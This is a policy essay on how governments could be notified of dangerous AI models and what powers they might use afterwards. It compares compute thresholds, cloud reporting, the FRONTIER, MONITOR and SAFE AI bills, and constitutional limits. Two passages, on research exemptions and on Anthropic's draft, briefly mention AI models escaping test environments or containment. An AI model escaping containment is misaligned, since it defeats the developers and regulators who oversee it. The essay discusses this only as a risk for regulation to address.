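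Those models create pressure to raise the threshold, whereas the drift described above is a reason to lower it. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models has to rise as companies build larger ones, while one meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act takes the first approach, since the guidelines define high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the time, not by a fixed level. A model that could help build a weapon might therefore drop out of the category because newer models had overtaken it.

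If officials kept lowering the computing threshold to cover the same ability, the duty would eventually apply to many ordinary developers. Epoch AI's best guess is that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 10²³ within three years, and the Commission regards 10²³ as typical for a model with one billion parameters. Officials could delay that expansion by lowering the threshold only for abilities against which society still has no good defence.

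### Identity checks and reports by cloud companies

Small developers often rent their computing, so a government could ask cloud companies to report instead. There are a limited number of these companies, and they already keep records of who used which machines and for how long. Reports would also not go missing because a customer didn't know about the duty.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule under Biden's order that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of each foreign customer and to report when one used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump had signed at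 the end of his first term.

SB 1047 would have gone further by making cloud companies monitor their customers' AI development. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that this raised fears of surveillance and of companies having to share business information with competitors. The second fear is reasonable, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and build their own models. Reporting only to a government agency would keep the information from other developers, but the cloud company would still have to look more closely at what its customers were doing.

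Cloud reports work much better for large training runs than for modifications. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million H100 hours, or about 9,600 chips running for a month, and no cloud company could overlook a customer that large. The person who modifies Kimi uses about 1,300 H100 hours. A reporting threshold low enough to include that person would also include a vast number of businesses that use the same chips for weather forecasts, films or medical research.

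The thresholds would need revision here too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if the number of chips needed for a given model falls about threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. It concludes that monitoring must either start broad or expand over time.

### A duty on whoever first publishes the weights

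Thousands of people may modify an open-weight model, but one organisation publishes it first. If that organisation gave notice some weeks before publication, officials could test the model before the weights spread.

The AI Act already assigns responsibility to roughly the right people. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model in a public library is the developer who uploaded it, not the library's owner. But the duty to notify starts at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Epoch AI's estimates for several leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴. A lower threshold for models with public weights could cover all three. Regulators could justify the difference on the grounds that a company can withdraw or correct a model that it runs on its own servers, but not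 one that others have downloaded.

A notification duty would depend heavily on foreign companies complying, since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The EU has some influence over developers that want European customers. The United States has no comparable duty, and a Chinese company with no American business would have little reason to obey one.

### A short notice from individuals

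The encryption email is a precedent for asking individuals directly. An AI version could contain the address of the published weights, the name of the original model and a sentence on why it was modified.

If the duty covered every modified model, officials would receive far more emails than they could read, most of them about models that write poetry or summarise contracts. Limiting the duty to models trained for hacking or for work with dangerous pathogens would keep the list of notified models short enough to use. The penalty should be small, because many people would forget the rule or never hear of it.

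Officials could test the models on the list and would know whom to contact if one was used in an attack. But someone who modified a model at home and kept it private would not have to give notice under this rule, and officials would not learn about that person from cloud companies' or publishers' reports either.

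## What a government may do once it has been told

An authority that receives a notice about a model may be able to file the notice, ask questions, test the model, delay its deployment, impose conditions or refuse permission. Laws differ in which of these powers they grant and in what happens if the authority does nothing. The second difference matters a great deal when the authority is small and the developer wants to deploy quickly.

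### From filing to refusal

The table runs from the weakest response to the strongest, with examples from rules on AI, encryption and biology.

| Response | What officials do | If they do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Record the notice | The developer carries on | The email about published encryption code |
| Ask questions | Demand more information | The developer carries on and owes no further answers | The compute reports BIS proposed in 2024 |
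| Test | Examine the model themselves | The developer carries on, unless the law makes release depend on the test | Early access under Executive Order 14409 |
| Delay | Hold the activity back for a fixed time | The developer may proceed when the time runs out | The 30-day review of sensitive encryption products |
| Impose conditions | Allow the activity only with certain safeguards | No conditions apply, unless the law requires a decision first | Risk plans for dual-use biological research |
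| Refuse | Forbid the activity | The developer must wait if it needs approval, and may proceed if it does not | China's generative AI filing |

A government's power to refuse a release can either require developers to get approval before releasing a model, as a licensing law does, or let them release it unless officials step in, as an emergency power does. Officials can stop a dangerous model either way, but if an overworked office fails to act on one, only the licensing law keeps it from being released.

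A 30-day deadline can stretch to months if officials may pause the clock whenever they have a question, as BIS can when an encryption filing is incomplete.

Whether it is worse to wrongly allow a release or wrongly delay one depends partly on whether the developer can undo it. A company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published weights. A law could therefore let a hosted model go ahead if officials miss the deadline, but make a developer wait for an answer before publishing the weights of a very capable model.

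### The 90-day notice for new chemicals

The United States has tried both approaches with the chemical industry. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make or import a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days for good reason. If it took no action by then, the company could start production.

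The law did not require companies to test a chemical before giving notice. GAO reported in 2005 that, by the EPA's estimate, only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. Officials usually had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar ones. Unless the company planned to make large quantities, the EPA also had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could demand tests, which was difficult without test results. Biden's AI order had the same weakness, since it did not require tests either.

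Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA has had to make a decision on every notice. If it finds that a chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may start production at once. If it knows too little, or thinks the chemical may pose such a risk, it must issue an order that limits the risk, for example by requiring protective equipment or further tests. If it finds that the chemical does pose an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban it. The 90-day deadline remains, but a company can no longer start production just because the EPA has missed it. The EPA must refund the fee and still make the decision.

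The EPA has often missed the deadline since then, with hundreds of notices waiting at a time. Chemical companies complain that the delays hold back new products, including some that would replace more harmful ones. The benefit is harder to measure, because nobody knows which of the chemicals the EPA now restricts would have hurt people. But the change clearly shifted the burden of the agency's understaffing from the public to the companies.

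The chemicals law also makes notification easier for small-scale work. A company can make small amounts of a chemical solely for research, under expert supervision, without notifying the government. One that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a shorter, 30-day review. AI rules could adopt the shorter review for small developers. The research exemption would work badly for AI, because a few grams of a chemical can harm few people, whereas a model used only for a company's own research might break out of its test environment or weaken the company's security.

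### The Great American AI Act and the first FRONTIER Act

Between June and December 2026, members of Congress and one AI company proposed several measures that would give the federal government a firmer legal basis for responding to dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft Great American AI Act. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes a $500 million revenue threshold, with safety reports due before deployment. The draft's licensed private auditors would report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to an opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. If an auditor found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

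The draft also proposed three years of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the clause covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that such sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

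The sponsors narrowed that clause after seven weeks of comments, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. On 23 July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which covers any developer that has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue must also register, publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and send confidential summaries of internal-use risks, usually every three months.

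Companies with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue form a third group, and must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in this group. The $1 billion spending test would include some well-funded laboratories that California's revenue test leaves out.

The bill sets no review period before release. The main power it grants is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for letting the Commerce Department intervene only in such cases and for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law.

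An order would start as provisional, based on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

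Under this bill, a company could have to keep a model offline for 135 days under one provisional order and one final order. It could challenge the final order in court, but it could not challenge the provisional order until the final one was issued, except to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. Anthropic's Fable was offline for less than three weeks in June 2026. A shutdown of that length could begin and end before any judge considered whether it was justified.

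The bill would make a shutdown more orderly than Anthropic's was. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end it, and the Secretary would have to produce the evidence at the hearing. The bill would also forbid federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of June might still be possible, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could argue that this was a different ground.

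An order would extend to modified versions of the named model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly acted with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked independently would probably not have to stop. The department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if training kept getting more efficient, officials could not extend the rules to dangerous models that fell below the threshold.

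The bill's preemption clause covers state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. It has no end date, while the draft's clause would have lasted three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The House sent the bill to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

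### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out its main terms. Outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

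The draft would override much the same state laws as the July FRONTIER Act. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, argued that this would probably make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law. He also argued that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a model available. Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's.

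After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost two products after a letter that came with no public evidence. Having a judge examine the evidence before a shutdown protects against a mistaken or vindictive one. But the case would take time to prepare, and the developer could publish the weights in the meantime. Judges can reduce this problem by issuing temporary orders within hours, but the department would still need convincing evidence when it knew least. The July FRONTIER Act handles emergencies better because the Secretary can act first and justify the order afterwards. The Act would be fairer to developers if a court could review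 the provisional order within days.

### The December bills

Support for stronger powers had been growing in the Senate too. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models. Their draft would still have overridden state AI laws.

By early December three bills had moved further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

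The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both bills would rely on private verifiers to assess models.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as giving CAISI enough power to ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state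 protections in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

| Proposal | Trigger | Review before release | Power to block | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June | Revenue above $500 million | Safety report due, but no approval needed | An attorney general asks a court | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
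| FRONTIER Act, July | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for big spenders | Public report due by deployment, but no waiting period | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Overrides laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Frontier development | Outside evaluation, but no approval needed | The Commerce Department asks a court | Overrides similar laws and stops states suspending models |
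| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Private assessment, but no approval needed | Yes, held by the government | Keeps stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | The developer waits for approval | The government withholds approval | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government testing against set standards | The Commerce Secretary blocks release | Keeps stronger laws |

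The SAFE AI draft is the most promising for early notice. Evaluators working inside a company would see a model before the company's staff put it to use, so a separate notice would add little. The July FRONTIER Act might give officials a risk summary at about that time, or up to three months later.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, the evaluators would start work in July 2028. Open-weight models catch up quickly, so by then anyone might be able to download a model far stronger than today's frontier models. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but until then the Secretary would have to use them without the evaluators' tests. A duty only to notify needs much less preparation and could start within weeks.

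The bills will also lapse if Congress does not pass them before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

### Enough people to finish the tests

A right to test models is of little use if the office responsible cannot test them in time. OpenAI's plan for federal legislation would require developers to submit models for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release for the requirement to have real force.

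By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month since its predecessor signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. This is a respectable pace for voluntary work, but an agency running a compulsory scheme could not choose when models arrived.

Suppose that five companies each submit six models a year and that a proper test takes six people 30 days. On average, the office has

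5 × 6 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 models

under test at once, which requires about 15 testers. Now suppose that four companies submit models in the same week, as competitors often do. The office needs 24 testers to finish on time, but 15 can handle only two models properly. If developers may proceed after 30 days, two of the four go out untested. If they need approval, two companies wait for 60 days. The office could avoid both outcomes by employing more testers than it usually needs, which is hard to defend in a budget.

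Private verifiers are the usual answer to a shortage of officials. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's case for compulsory vetting, ranks them and CAISI as the two strongest options. The Washington Examiner piece argues that licensing private verifiers is better than simply funding CAISI because the necessary tests do not yet exist. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a network of private assessors would have to be built from scratch, and that with roughly five frontier laboratories to examine, government testers might be faster and more independent. That seems right for the first few years, since both systems would recruit from the same small group of specialists.

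The July FRONTIER Act tries to attract private verifiers by protecting them from most lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Careless verifiers could lose their licences, but protecting them from lawsuits removes another reason to be careful. Verifiers would also have to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, so officials would at least hear about the worst cases from someone other than the developer.

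The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would give developers' other duties consequences, but that OpenAI's plan mentions liability only as a principle. A developer that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to take safety seriously even while CAISI was busy with a competitor's model. But few small developers could pay for a catastrophe, so liability works best on the companies that officials already watch most closely.

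### Compelled speech and prior restraint

A notification duty forces a company to make statements, and the First Amendment limits what the government may force people to say. Courts are usually more lenient when a law requires plain facts about a business than when it requires an opinion on a disputed subject. In November 2025 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a California law that made companies publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, but refused to block a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The court gave no reasons, so the orders are only weak evidence that it relied on this distinction. Reporting how much compute was used to train a model resembles reporting emissions, while publishing an account of the model's catastrophic risks is closer to publishing a climate-risk report.

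In March 2026 another federal judge refused to suspend a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI had argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that laws requiring factual disclosure about AI can survive these objections. A requirement to report dates, compute and test results privately is even easier to defend, because companies routinely file facts with regulators that the public never sees. A law that requires a company's opinion of its own risks would be easier to defend if the company gave that opinion to officials in confidence.

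Making a developer wait raises the separate problem of prior restraint, the ground on which Daniel Bernstein won his rulings about encryption code. How far it applies to AI depends on whether a model or its output counts as speech. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to decide at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Supporters of licensing can also point out that the government already approves medical devices and aircraft systems that contain software, because of what the software does in use. That argument is stronger for a hosted service than for published weights and code, which researchers read and study.

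If courts did treat releasing a model as speech, whether a law restricting release survived would depend heavily on its procedures. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing authority to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if it wanted to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof in court. Anthropic's draft comes closest to this standard. The July FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary at the hearing, but its delay before a court can review an order would be hard to defend. The MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to challenge if it let officials leave an application unanswered. A law that required developers to notify the government but let them release without waiting for a response would avoid the problem almost entirely.

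### Trade secrets, public records and theft

Developers worry that what they tell the government will reach their competitors. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority. In 1984 the Supreme Court also held that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for revealing pesticide data that the government had promised to keep confidential. But Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted when the law already allowed officials to disclose it. An AI law should therefore specify, before companies file anything, what officials will keep secret.

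Information is more likely to leak through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, than through a dishonest employee. The act exempts confidential business information, and a 2019 Supreme Court decision made that exemption fairly broad. The July FRONTIER Act adds another exemption, but only for verifiers' reports and their supporting material. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks fall under a different section, so officials would have to rely on the general exemptions to withhold them, unless the sponsors added a sentence extending the new exemption to them.

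Too much secrecy would also be a mistake. Under the old chemicals law, companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 per cent of their notices, according to GAO's 2005 report. Since 2016 companies have had to justify most such claims, which generally expire after ten years unless renewed. A similar rule for AI could protect training methods for years while requiring officials to publish, after a few months, which models they had tested and what they had found.

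Theft is harder to prevent. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, one of the agencies that now run the voluntary AI framework, kept security plans that the law required chemical plants' owners to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but warned that they might have seen it.

The best way for the agency to protect sensitive information is to hold less of it. A notice does not need to contain a model's weights, and officials can test a model on the developer's own machines, as the SAFE AI Act's evaluators presumably would. A thief who stole a notice might then learn that a company had a model with strong hacking skills, but could not run the model. That knowledge would still help a foreign intelligence service choose its next target, so the agency would need good security even for short notices.

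### Political misuse

Officials who can delay a model can also use that power to punish a critic or help a friend. Anthropic has already faced this danger. The Defense Secretary labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused his terms. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. The next month, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

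In August, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration which legal powers it meant to use to restrict models and which officials would make the decisions (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026; *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Their letter listed seven agencies and offices that might be involved, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Council. A developer that does not know who is deciding cannot easily tell whether the reasons for a restriction are technical or political.

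Congress may still have reason to create a power to block models. The executive branch already has export controls, government contracts and informal pressure, and the dispute over whether the 2026 scheme is really voluntary arose without any new law. A statute can require written reasons, deadlines and a chance to appeal. The July FRONTIER Act requires all three and makes the Secretary send each order to Congress within three days. But it requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so if a provisional order expired, the public might never learn why a model had been unavailable for six weeks.

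A statute would help less against a quiet request. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not threaten a business with regulatory action to make it suppress somebody else's speech, but a company has to sue to benefit from such a ruling, and few will sue the agency that reviews their next model. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a release, along with the reason, and report it to committee leaders from both parties. Officials would have less leverage under a pure notification duty because the developer would not need their approval. They could still pass a competitor's launch date to a favoured company, so even the weakest duty needs limits on who may see the notices and a record of who has opened them.
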